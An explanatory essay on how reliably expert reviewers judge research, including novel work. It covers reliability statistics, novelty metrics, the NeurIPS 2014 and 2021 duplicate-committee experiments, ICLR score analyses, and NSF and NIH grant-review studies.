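# How reliably expert reviewers judge novel research, and what follows for judging research done by AI

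## What it means to judge research reliably

In peer review, specialists assess research before a journal or conference publishes it or a funder pays for it. Their assessments shape what scientists read and what research they can afford to do. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) puts the research money that expert review allocates in the United States at more than $40 billion a year. AI systems now produce research too, and someone has to judge its quality. How far to trust that judgment depends on how well experts judge research in general, and especially research unlike anything they know.

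### How review works

An author sends a finished paper to a journal or, in computer science, often to a conference. The journal's editor, or a conference "area chair" who handles a batch of related papers, picks a few reviewers who work in or near the field. Each reviewer reads the paper alone, writes a report and usually scores the paper for qualities such as soundness, significance and novelty. At many conferences, the authors can then reply and the reviewers discuss the paper. The editor or chairs decide whether to accept it, relying heavily on the reviewers' recommendations.

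Grant proposals are reviewed in a similar way, except that the research has mostly not been done yet. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) describes the process at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. Typically, three assigned reviewers score each application from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The weakest applications are then dropped, and a panel meets to discuss and score the rest. Panel members tend to stay very close to the assigned reviewers' scores, so those few reviewers have a lot of influence. Some funders skip the meeting and rely mainly on the average of the reviewers' scores.

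### Noise and bias in a small example

Reliability is the degree to which independent reviewers or committees give the same work the same judgement. Validity is the degree to which a judgement matches what it should measure, such as whether the work is correct or how important it later proves. Noise is error that makes judgements of the same work vary with who happened to review it. Bias is error that many reviewers share in the same direction. Averaging over more reviewers reduces noise but not bias.

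The invented scores below, out of 10, show both. The last column gives each paper's true worth, which no real committee ever sees.

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Average | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Paper B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Paper C | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Paper D (highly novel) | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

Reviewer 1 scores Paper A two points higher than Reviewer 2 does, and Paper B two points lower. This disagreement is noise, and for papers A, B and C it cancels out in the average, though in real life it would cancel only roughly. Paper D's three scores are no further apart than the other papers' scores, so someone looking only at the scores would notice nothing odd. But all three are too low, by three points on average. If the conference has room for two papers, it accepts A and B and rejects D, which is as good as the best paper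 it accepts. Asking thirty more reviewers of the same kind would not help, because their average would be the paper's consensus quality, meaning the average score it would get from every qualified reviewer, and for Paper D that is also too low.

Researchers usually express agreement as an inter-rater reliability coefficient. In the version that Erosheva and colleagues use, it is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between papers:

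reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance between papers and σ² is the variance among reviewers of the same paper. A reliability of 1 means that reviewers of the same paper always give it the same score. At 0, two scores for the same paper are no more alike than two scores for different papers, so a score carries information only about the reviewer. In the table, τ² is about 2.6 and σ² is 1, which gives a reliability of 0.72 for a single reviewer. Averaging n reviewers shrinks σ² to σ²/n, so the three-reviewer committee has a reliability of 0.89, which is excellent by the usual standards, but it still got Paper D badly wrong.

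The coefficient also depends on which papers are included. With only papers B and D, and the same reviewers and scores, it falls from 0.72 to 0.14, because the gap between the two papers' average scores is small compared with the scatter in the scores. A low coefficient for a batch of similar papers may therefore mean only that the papers were hard to tell apart.

A correlation, by contrast, measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means they move in perfect step, −1 means they move in exactly opposite directions, and 0 means that high numbers in one list tend to go with neither high nor low numbers in the other. If a reviewer marks every paper exactly two points below a colleague, their scores correlate at 1, although the reliability coefficient would be lower because of the gap. Correlations are commonly used to check scores against a later result,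 such as citations. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two lists have in common, so a correlation of 0.3 amounts to only 9%. In the table, the average scores correlate with true worth at 0.66. Without Paper D, the correlation would be 1.

Reliability limits how closely scores can track the true worth of research. Under the standard assumptions, the correlation between scores and true worth cannot exceed the square root of the scores' reliability, so a reviewer whose scores have a reliability of 0.3 can reach a correlation of at most about 0.55. But high reliability does not guarantee accuracy, since reviewers can agree perfectly and all be wrong.

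### Novelty, intellectual distance and risk

Paper D was "highly novel", a phrase people use for at least three different things. Strict novelty is how far a work departs from all existing research, whoever is reading it. Intellectual distance is how far the work lies from a particular reviewer's expertise. Boudreau and colleagues describe novelty as making a reviewer look beyond the frontier of knowledge, and distance as making the reviewer look across it. A routine study of soil bacteria is far from a heart surgeon's expertise but not novel, while a startling idea about heart valves may be both novel and close to the surgeon's own work.

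The distinction matters because the two need different remedies. An editor can reduce the distance by finding a better-matched reviewer, but no reviewer will already know a result that is new to everyone.

Risk is also distinct from novelty. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, use the word for uncertainty about whether a project can succeed. The hypothesis may be wrong, the team may fail to carry out the experiments, a rival may finish first, or colleagues may refuse to accept the result. One of their examples is the race in the late 1970s to make insulin with recombinant DNA. The approach was fairly familiar, since the basic gene-splicing methods already existed, and people saw little scientific risk. The project was still risky because the work was hard to execute and the competition was fierce. The Human Genome Project, by contrast, was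 very likely to succeed when it began, given earlier advances in sequencing, and people expected its results to matter enormously. A project can therefore deliver something new at low risk. In Azoulay and Greenblatt's own data on NIH grant renewals, novelty and risk even move in opposite directions, so a study of one is poor evidence about the other.

### How researchers measure novelty

To test whether reviewers mishandle novel work, a researcher first has to identify which work is novel. Liu and Zhai (2026) point out in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* that a paper is novel only relative to some body of earlier work. Anyone measuring novelty therefore has to start by choosing what to compare the paper with.

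The best-known method of measuring a paper's novelty uses its reference list. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, trace it to work by Uzzi and colleagues in 2013. It takes every pair of journals that a paper cites, compares how often that pair appears across the literature with how often it would appear by chance, and scores the paper on its most unusual pairs. A paper citing both a fisheries journal and a topology journal scores high. But the journals a paper cites are a very rough guide to its ideas. The method can give a low score to a paper that overturns a field of mathematics if it cites only that field's journals, and a high score to a routine study that spans two departments. Zhao and Zhang cite one test in which the measure overlapped with interdisciplinarity. They also cite a small number of interviews in which researchers who wrote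 landmark papers said their references had played hardly any part in how the idea arose.

Keywords allow a finer measure of novelty. Librarians at the US National Library of Medicine tag biomedical papers with terms from a controlled list. Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian tag grant proposals in the same way, then counted what fraction of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. A proposal with 12 keywords, about the average in their data, has 66 pairs. This method detects new combinations of known things, but it misses a surprising answer to an old question if the keywords have all appeared together before. It also doesn't distinguish keywords that name the contribution from those that name only the topic, and the official list covers only biomedicine.

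The obvious alternative is to ask experts. Anajama (2026), in *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project*, reports on a project in which over 41,000 experts rated the novelty of 37,480 recent papers from all disciplines. The project's lead, Sarah Otner, described the raters as "(statistically) noisy, disagreeable humans". Ben Steyn of the UK government's metascience unit saw a good deal of consensus despite the disagreement, and said software could detect it more reliably than any one person. This gives some hope that the noise can be overcome, but the consensus could still be wrong.

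Expert reviewers also seem to call a paper novel partly because they like it. Liu and Zhai took papers from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference whose reviewers scored novelty in 2022 and 2023, and kept the 100 highest- and 100 lowest-rated on which reviewers agreed. For technical novelty, the high and low groups matched the accept and reject decisions 93.5% of the time. One automatic novelty checker's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' ratings, but the correlation vanished among accepted papers alone, so the checker had apparently been picking up general quality. Some of the overlap between novelty ratings and decisions is expected, since novelty is a reason to accept a paper, and picking the extremes exaggerates it. The review form also combined "novelty and significance" in one question. Even so, it is circular to use reviewers' novelty ratings to test whether reviewers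 dislike novelty.

These methods agree with each other only a little, so they probably do not all measure the same thing. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 874 papers that experts had tagged as novel on a recommendation site with similar papers that had no such tag. On the paper's own keyword measure, the tagged papers averaged 0.138 and the others 0.135, while scores typically varied by about 0.09 from paper to paper. The gap was wider for papers tagged as an interesting hypothesis (0.157 against 0.135). The journal-pair measure did worse, and it rated papers with the most common tag, "new finding", as slightly less novel than untagged ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their measure aligns well with expert judgement. That seems generous for a difference of 0.003, although the comparison is rough, because an untagged paper may be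 one that no expert on the site looked at. Two studies of "novel" work may therefore be studying rather different sets of papers.

### Why nobody can simply check the answers

The table had a column for true worth, which real studies almost never have. Boudreau and colleagues call this a deep and fundamental challenge, and say that a proposal's quality is hard to establish even after someone has carried out the research. They also say that applicants abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the lines of research behind them. When that happens, nobody produces the evidence that would show a rejection was a mistake.

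Studies of reviewers usually use citations and prizes as substitutes for the merit of research. These come late and reflect fashion as well as merit, and a prestigious journal or a large grant can help produce them. Zhao and Zhang note that Gregor Mendel's work on heredity waited 34 years for recognition. A study that checked after ten years would have counted a reviewer's dismissal of that work as a correct judgment.

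Some aspects of research quality are easier to verify than others. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality*, a study of reviewing at a physics journal, treats rigour as arguably the most critical of the three and the least subjective. Whether a proof contains an error is a matter of fact, and somebody can eventually point to the error. Importance has no such test, so how often experts are right depends on which quality they are judging.

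### Why good reviewers may disagree

Because they can't check reviewers' judgments against the truth, many researchers study how well reviewers agree, and the agreement they find looks poor. *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (Lee, 2012) compares single-reviewer reliabilities for grant proposals, which run from 0.19 to 0.37, with those for other kinds of assessment. Intelligence tests score above 0.9, essay marking about 0.6 and the Rorschach inkblot test about 0.2. Specialists in mental testing consider reliabilities as low as those for grant proposals damning.

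Lee thinks the verdict is too quick because it depends on every submission having a single underlying quality that all reviewers are trying to measure. Editors often choose reviewers to judge different things, such as one for the statistics and another for the theory. If the theory is excellent and the statistics are badly flawed, a 9 from the theory reviewer and a 3 from the statistics reviewer are both correct, and they are more useful to the editor than two 6s.

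Reviewers can also share a criterion and apply it differently. Lee takes this point from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who observed that two scientists may both value accuracy and still disagree about which theory is more accurate. Similarly, a preference for novelty in medicine favours trials in which a new therapy beats the standard one, while in the social and behavioural sciences it favours new effects over repeats of old experiments. Lee also draws on an analysis of more than 400 reviews of 153 psychology manuscripts, in which two reviewers of the same paper rarely made the same criticism. Mostly they had noticed different things rather than contradicted each other.

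This is a good defence of disagreement between individual reviewers, but it has limits, as Lee acknowledges. Nobody has measured how much of the disagreement is reasonable, and an author whose paper is rejected because of who happened to read it has still been unlucky. The defence is also weaker for whole committees. If each committee has a statistician and a theorist, their different viewpoints should largely balance out, and two committees should reach similar decisions. The experiments at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that gave the same papers to two separate committees, are therefore a tougher test than any comparison of two reviewers.

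Agreement between reviewers cannot reveal the error in Paper D. Boudreau and colleagues, who ran a grant competition at a medical school as an experiment, describe two possibilities. If a reviewer's score is the true quality plus random error, then scores for unfamiliar work should be more scattered but right on average, and a funder can fix the problem by paying for more reviewers. If experts instead misread new ideas by forcing them into old patterns, the average itself shifts, and adding reviewers only makes the committee more confident in its mistake. A low average for novel work would not be enough to show bias, because novel projects might really turn out worse. Bias would be a novelty penalty, meaning a lower score for a highly novel work than for an equally good conventional one. We therefore need evidence on whether experts are merely less consistent about unfamiliar work or are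 wrong about it in a predictable direction.

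## Conference papers reviewed by two committees

In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two committees that worked separately. Each committee took its papers through the whole process, from first reviews to a decision, so the results show how often the decision on a paper would change if different qualified people had handled it.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's programme chairs. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random for review by two committees, and 166 completed the process. They split the reviewers between the committees at random, and split the area chairs by hand so that both committees covered the conference's range of subjects. Each committee assigned at least three reviewers to each paper. Submitting authors knew their papers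 were duplicates because they had to answer two sets of reviews. The reviewers did not know which papers were duplicates, but the area chairs did, and Cortes and Lawrence cannot rule out that some chairs went slightly easier on those papers.

The 2021 programme chairs closed that gap. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that they gave each duplicated paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split these people at random between two copies of the paper. A different senior area chair oversaw each copy, and the organisers told neither committee that a second copy existed. Just before the first reviews arrived, they told authors about the duplication and instructed them to answer each set of reviews separately and keep the experiment confidential. At that point 882 duplicated papers were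 still under review.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |

The 580 papers in the last cell include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews.

The third row shows the disagreement rate, the share of all papers that one committee accepts and the other rejects. The 2014 figure was close to what people had expected. Before the results came out, Cortes guessed 25%, Lawrence guessed 20%, and the median forecast on a prediction site was around 30%. The outcry came when people worked out what the figure meant for the accepted papers.

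### How much better than chance

Two committees that reject most papers will agree on many of them even if they choose at random, so the 23% disagreement rate should be compared with the rate expected by chance. If each committee independently accepted papers at random with probability p, the first would accept a paper and the second reject it with probability p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so the committees would disagree on a fraction 2p(1 − p) of papers. In 2021 the two committees accepted 206 and 195 of the 882 papers, an average of 22.7%. With p = 0.227, the disagreement rate expected by chance is 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. The actual rate of 23.0% is about a third lower. In 2014, when the acceptance rate was about 25%, the rate expected by chance was 37.5%, and the actual rate was 31% lower.

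The flip rate is the share of papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected. In 2021 the two committees made 401 acceptances, and in 203 of those cases the other committee rejected the paper, a flip rate of 50.6%. If both committees had chosen papers by lottery, the rate would have been 77.3%. So if NeurIPS had rerun its reviewing with new people, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. Rejections were more stable. The other committee accepted only 14.9% of rejected papers, compared with 22.7% by lottery. These figures all come from the same 203 split decisions, so they are not separate evidence. The flip rate is higher than the disagreement rate because it leaves out the many papers that both committees rejected.

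The 2014 flip rate was almost the same, 49.5%, but it is based on only 43 or 44 acceptances per committee. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that a second committee would also accept between 38% and 64% of accepted papers. The 2021 experiment matters mainly because it narrowed that range.

Counting the 118 withdrawn papers as agreements makes the 2021 committees look a little more consistent than they were, because no committee reached a final decision on those papers. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, leaves them out and finds that the committees disagreed on 203 of the remaining 764, or 26.6%. The acceptance rate among these papers is 26.2%, so the disagreement expected from a lottery also rises, to 38.7%, and the committees' advantage over chance shrinks from 35% to 31%. That matches 2014 almost exactly. The two experiments give no sign that reviewing became more random as the conference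 grew more than fivefold, although many people believed it had.

Scores carry more information than accept-or-reject decisions. The two committees' average scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.575 when authors first saw their reviews. The correlation was 0.586 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had discussed the papers, so discussion barely increased the committees' agreement. In 2014, the correlation was 0.55.

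Because the committees are interchangeable, this correlation also estimates a committee's reliability. At 0.586, it is well below the 0.89 of the invented committee in the previous section. Huang calculates that it implies a reliability of 0.32 for a single reviewer if each committee had three reviewers, or 0.26 if each had four. Both values fall inside the range Lee reported for grant proposals.

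### Why the committees split

Many of the split decisions were close calls. In 2021, area chairs could note that a decision could move up or down a level. Beygelzimer and colleagues recalculated the disagreement rate without counting a split when, for example, one committee rejected a paper and the other accepted it but noted that a rejection would also be fine. The rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%, which still leaves about 140 papers on which at least one committee firmly disagreed with the other. On 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

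The organisers then showed the chairs of split papers what the other committee had written and asked for their views. In 48% of the answers, the chairs said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right. These percentages are rough, because the answers covered 99 of the 203 split papers, and chairs from both committees replied for just 18. Some chairs described real disputes about how much a contribution was worth. Others found that one committee had caught a serious problem that the other had missed, such as a faulty proof or very similar earlier work.

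Reviewers overlook a great deal. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used an AI model to break the public reviews from the 2021 experiment into individual points. Only 34.3% of the points that one committee's reviewers made also appeared in the other committee's reviews. Of the distinct issues, 81% came from just one reviewer each. They estimate that one reviewer mentions about 6% of the issues that an unlimited number of similar reviewers would raise. This agrees with the older analysis of psychology reviews that Lee drew on, in which reviewers mostly noticed different things. But it also weakens the charitable reading of that finding, because if each committee sees a small and different sample of a paper's problems, its decision depends partly on which problems its reviewers happened to raise.

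Some of the criticisms were also wrong. The AI model judged that 18.2% of the concrete criticisms it could check against the paper were clearly refuted by it. The true share is probably lower, because the model read the final version, in which authors may have fixed problems that reviewers had pointed out.

Cortes and Lawrence measured how much personal opinion affected reviewers' scores, using about 6,000 scores from the whole 2014 conference. They treated each score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper (1.27). After they corrected for leniency, about half of the variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers did not share.

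Even that may overstate the reviewers' reliability. By the formula in the previous section, averaging three reviewers with those variances should give a committee reliability of about 0.75, but the two committees' scores correlated at only 0.55. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) calculated that a correlation of 0.55 implies much noisier reviewers, with a reliability of about 0.29 each. A likely reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee read each other's reviews and adjust their scores. The resulting agreement is mistaken for agreement about the paper's quality, although a new committee would not share it. Reliability estimates based on reviewers who have talked to each other are therefore likely to be too high.

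### Choosing the very best papers

NeurIPS picks a few accepted papers for talks ("orals") or for a lesser honour ("spotlights"), and presents the rest as posters. In 2021 one set of committees chose 29 of the duplicated papers for these honours and the other chose 25. They agreed on 3 papers, compared with about one expected by chance. The two sides picked 48 spotlights in total, and the other committee rejected 26 of them.

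Beygelzimer and colleagues used the chairs' notes on close calls to work out what would have happened if the conference had been stricter or more lenient.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Flip rate | Flip rate by lottery | Improvement on lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% | 8% |
| Actual list without posters the chairs would have let go | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% | 25% |
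| Actual list | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% | 35% |
| Actual list plus rejects the chairs would have let in | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% | 35% |

The flip rate rises partly because two short lists drawn at random rarely overlap. But the last column shows that the committees also lose most of their advantage over chance as the list gets shorter. To reach the top 3%, a paper usually needs some luck with its reviewers as well as merit, and that luck doesn't carry over to the second committee.

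The way NeurIPS picks spotlights and orals also adds noise. Chairs consider things other than scores, such as whether a paper would interest a broad audience. Arbuzov and colleagues read values off a chart in the 2021 results and found that if each committee had picked its highest-scoring papers, about 25% of one list would have appeared on the other, compared with 11% for the chairs' choices. In their simulation of the conference, a paper in the top 0.5% by readers' shared judgment is accepted 98% of the time but becomes a spotlight or an oral only 37% of the time.

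Hannah Bast, a computer scientist at the University of Freiburg, ran a smaller test at a 2018 algorithms conference and described the results in Communications of the ACM's *PART 1: From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*. Two 12-person committees reviewed the same 51 submissions, and their accepted lists overlapped by 58%, somewhat more than at NeurIPS. Nine papers were "clear accepts" for one committee, meaning that every reviewer gave the top score, but the other committee rejected four of them. The committees agreed very well on the weakest papers. One had 20 clear rejects and the other 17, and no paper that was a clear reject for one committee came close to acceptance by the other.

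Discussion helped more in Bast's experiment than at NeurIPS. Among papers that had some chance of acceptance, the correlation between the two committees' rankings rose from 0.46 to 0.63 after reviewers discussed each paper. A later round, in which reviewers compared papers with each other, did not raise it further. Bast matched the committees carefully and chased people who stopped replying, and thinks a typical large conference would do worse. With 51 papers these numbers are uncertain, but they fit the pattern from NeurIPS that experts identify weak papers much more consistently than they identify the best ones.

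### Authors disagree about their own papers

Co-authors also disagree about the merits of their own papers, which makes it harder to blame all this disagreement on hurried reviewers. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked everyone with more than one submission to NeurIPS 2021 to rank their own papers by scientific contribution. When two co-authors had both ranked the same pair of joint papers without a tie, they disagreed about which was better 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

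Authors disagreed with the committees at about the same rate. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher in 34% of cases. Authors were also far too optimistic. The survey told them that the conference had recently accepted about 21% of submissions, but the median forecast for their own paper was a 70% chance of acceptance.

Reviewers do a little worse than co-authors on a comparable task. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that independent reviewers agree on which of two papers is better 61.0% of the time, across a large set of mostly machine-learning conferences. The comparison is unfair to the reviewers because different people scored the two papers in each pair, so a better paper could rank lower because its reviewer was harsher.

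Co-authors disagree about how to rank their joint papers, which suggests that more careful reviewing would not remove all of the disagreement between committees. Rastogi and colleagues go further, suggesting that it may be impossible to rank papers objectively, since even the people who know them best can't agree. That does not quite follow, because co-authors may favour the paper they worked on most, and two papers from one team are often close in quality. Also, only about a third of the requested rankings came back.

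### Whether reviewing has become noisier since 2021

NeurIPS has run the two-committee experiment only twice. Submissions have since risen from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, by Arbuzov and colleagues' count. In October 2026 Huang tried to make up for the lack of a newer experiment without duplicating any papers, using 134,912 public reviews of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025.

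Huang first estimates how much of each year's variation in scores comes from differences between papers rather than between reviewers of the same paper. The papers' share ranged from 38% to 58%. Huang then fits a second model to ICLR's actual decisions to turn a set of scores into an acceptance or a rejection, and simulates two committees for every paper. With the number of reviewers that ICLR typically used each year, the committees disagree on 20% to 25% of papers. Increasing each committee from two reviewers to four lowers that rate by only five to eight percentage points.

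Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, where the actual figure was 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers. With three reviewers per committee, the simulation gave 24.0%, which is within the margin of error. With four, probably the more realistic number, it gave 21.9%, which is too low. Discussion among reviewers could explain this, for the reason given earlier. So could the second model's assumption that scores fully determine the chair's decision. When Huang added some randomness at that step, the figure rose to 25.7%.

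A simulation with much more consistent reviewers clearly failed the check, but one with reviewers about twice as noisy passed. The 20% to 25% figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, although Huang does not claim to know the direction of the overall error.

Disagreement between committees shows no clear trend over the nine years. With committees held at two reviewers, it appears to rise by 0.62 percentage points a year when withdrawn papers are left out, but by only 0.21 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when Huang includes them. The share of papers withdrawn grew from zero in the 2017 data to 25% in 2025. Most of these were weak papers that any two committees would have rejected, so leaving them out raises the measured disagreement. ICLR also changed its scoring scale three times and moved from three reviewers to four in 2021. Nine yearly data points are too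 few to separate these effects, and Huang settled several details of the analysis after seeing results. A modest rise in disagreement is still quite possible.

### Scores from different research areas

All of these comparisons rely on a score meaning the same thing in every research area at a conference. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, tested this on 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026, which they sorted into 219 topics. Among papers with an average score of about 5.0, the acceptance rate was 52.6% in the five most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful.

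Those are the top and bottom of 55 topics with around 80 papers each, so comparing them exaggerates the gap. In 2026 alone, the typical difference between two topics at that score was 6.18 percentage points. Still, knowing a paper's topic improved predictions of its acceptance even after Xu and colleagues accounted for its score and year.

Chairs may still have treated all topics fairly. Reviewers in some areas may score more harshly, and a chair who knows this would be right to accept papers with lower scores in those areas. Xu and colleagues also suggest that reviewers judge novelty against the work they usually see, so the standard may differ between a fast-moving area and a mature one, but they did not test this directly.

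The finding exposes a limit of the two-committee experiments, which drew both committees for a paper from the same community of reviewers. If all the reviewers in an area are too harsh, or unimpressed by a certain kind of idea, both committees will reject the paper and their decisions will count as agreement.

### Which committee was right, and what about novel papers?

When two committees split, at least one of them made the wrong decision, if there was a right one. The experiments usually cannot show which. A few cases were clear. In 2021 the organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because the other committee had found what the organisers considered a fatal flaw. For most papers, no such finding settled the question, and comparing scores with later citations has its own problems.

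Even if the two committees had agreed, they could have shared a mistake. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if committees are going to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, since consistent ones would shut out the same kind of paper every time. If one committee in five likes an unconventional idea, its author can resubmit the paper and may eventually get it accepted, but resubmitting won't help if every committee misreads the idea.

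Neither experiment compared novel papers with conventional ones, so the flip rate for novel work could be higher or lower than 50%. The nearest evidence comes from the 2014 review form, on which reviewers also judged whether a paper was incremental or different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact on part of the community. The two committees' answers correlated at only 0.27, about half the figure for the main quality score. A yes-or-no answer is cruder than a ten-point score, which would lower the correlation anyway, and the question mixes originality with importance. The correlation also measures agreement on which papers are unusual, and reviewers could disagree about that but still score the unusual papers as consistently as the rest.

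## Grant proposals scored by separate reviewers and panels

Grant reviewers usually have only a plan to judge, whereas reviewers of a finished paper can check what the researchers did and found. NIH reviewers score an application's significance, innovation, approach, investigators and research environment, and then give it one overall score. Much of this is forecasting, because reviewers have to guess whether the method will work, what the results will be and whether anyone will care about them. We might therefore expect experts to agree less about proposals than about papers.

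### A second set of reviews at the National Science Foundation

The sociologists Stephen and Jonathan Cole and the statistician Gary Simon published the classic test in *Science* in 1981. They took 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had recently decided on, with 25 funded and 25 rejected in each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. They sent each proposal to a new group of about four reviewers, following the NSF's own mail-review procedure.

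Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, describes how the researchers compared the two sets of reviews. In each field, they ranked the 50 proposals once by the NSF reviewers' average scores and once by the new reviewers' averages. A quarter of the proposals were "reversals", meaning they were in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. The researchers concluded that a proposal's fate depends about half on the proposal and the applicant, and about half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

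The "half" comes from comparing 25% with chance. Two random rankings would put 50% of the proposals in different halves, so 25% is midway between chance and perfect agreement. The 25% isn't directly comparable to the 23% disagreement rate at NeurIPS in 2021, because NeurIPS accepted a much smaller share of papers and random selection there would have produced only 35% disagreement. Correlations are easier to compare. The two groups' average scores correlated at 0.60, 0.66 and 0.62 in the three fields, against 0.59 for the NeurIPS committees.

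Harnad objects to the word "reversal" and argues that the count adds nothing to the correlations except drama. The arithmetic supports him: if scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.6 implies that about 30% of proposals will land in different halves. The NSF also never had to fund exactly half of a pool of proposals, and its officers read the reviewers' comments as well as their scores. In economics they also had the advice of a panel, which the repeat left out. So we can't infer from the 25% how many real NSF decisions would have changed. But the correlations still show that a second group of qualified people would have ranked the proposals quite differently.

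Physicists and chemists reviewing NSF proposals agreed with each other no more than economists did. *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (Cicchetti, 1993) gives single-reviewer reliabilities for the NSF's original reviews of 0.25 in chemical dynamics, 0.32 in solid-state physics and 0.37 in economics. Cole's *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations* argues that reliability is low because researchers at the frontier of every science lack consensus, not because peer review is defective. That may be right, but hasty reading would also lower reliability.

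### No agreement on 25 cancer proposals

The most discouraging result comes from simulated NIH panels. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 real cancer proposals. The NIH had funded all 25, some only after revision and resubmission. The analysis used 83 scores that reviewers gave before any discussion.

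The estimated reliability was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Pier and colleagues concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research.

The team also compared the scores with the weaknesses listed in the reviewers' written critiques. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses, which surprised the team. One reviewer might score five weaknesses as a 2 and another as a 5.

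Adjusting for each reviewer's harshness would be easy but would probably help very little. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders, starting from a set of 134,991. Removing every reviewer's general leniency or strictness would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications, which no adjustment to the scale can fix.

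### Why a pool of strong proposals can give zero

When a study includes only strong proposals, the proposals differ little from one another, so the reliability coefficient falls even if the reviewers are just as precise. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee wrote their 2021 paper largely to answer researchers who had cited the reliability estimate of zero as proof that peer review is completely arbitrary.

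Suppose seven proposals have true qualities of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 on the NIH scale, where lower is better. Their variance, the average squared distance from their mean, is 4. Suppose also that each reviewer's score is typically off by 2 points, which gives an error variance of 4 for every proposal.

| Proposals in the study | Variance between proposals | Error variance | Reliability, one reviewer | Reliability, average of three |
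|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Best three (2, 3, 4) | 0.67 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Best two (2, 3) | 0.25 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The reviewers are equally good in every row. A researcher who saw only the best two proposals would think them almost useless.

The estimated variance between proposals can be exactly zero even when the true variance is not. Researchers can't observe this variance directly, so they take the variance of the proposals' average scores and subtract the part that reviewer error alone would produce. With three reviewers, that part is 4/3, or 1.33. For the best three proposals, the average scores should have a variance of about 2, but in a small sample it can easily come out below 1.33. The subtraction then gives a negative number, which the usual methods report as zero.

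Erosheva and colleagues then studied full ranges of submissions. In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications from 2014 to 2016, the reliability was 0.34 for a single reviewer's score and 0.61 for the average of three. In 72 applications to a programme reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, it was 0.37 for a single reviewer and 0.64 for the average of three. They use a rule of thumb that counts 0.60 to 0.74 as good. When they kept only about the best-scoring 70% of either set, the estimated reliability of a single reviewer fell to about zero.

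This shows that NIH reviewers can tell good applications from bad ones, but it only partly explains the zero. Erosheva and colleagues picked the best applications using the same scores whose reliability they then measured. An application made the top group partly because its reviewers were generous, so the cut removed more of the spread in average scores than a cut on true quality would have. In the study of 25 cancer proposals, by contrast, new reviewers scored proposals that the NIH's reviewers had already chosen.

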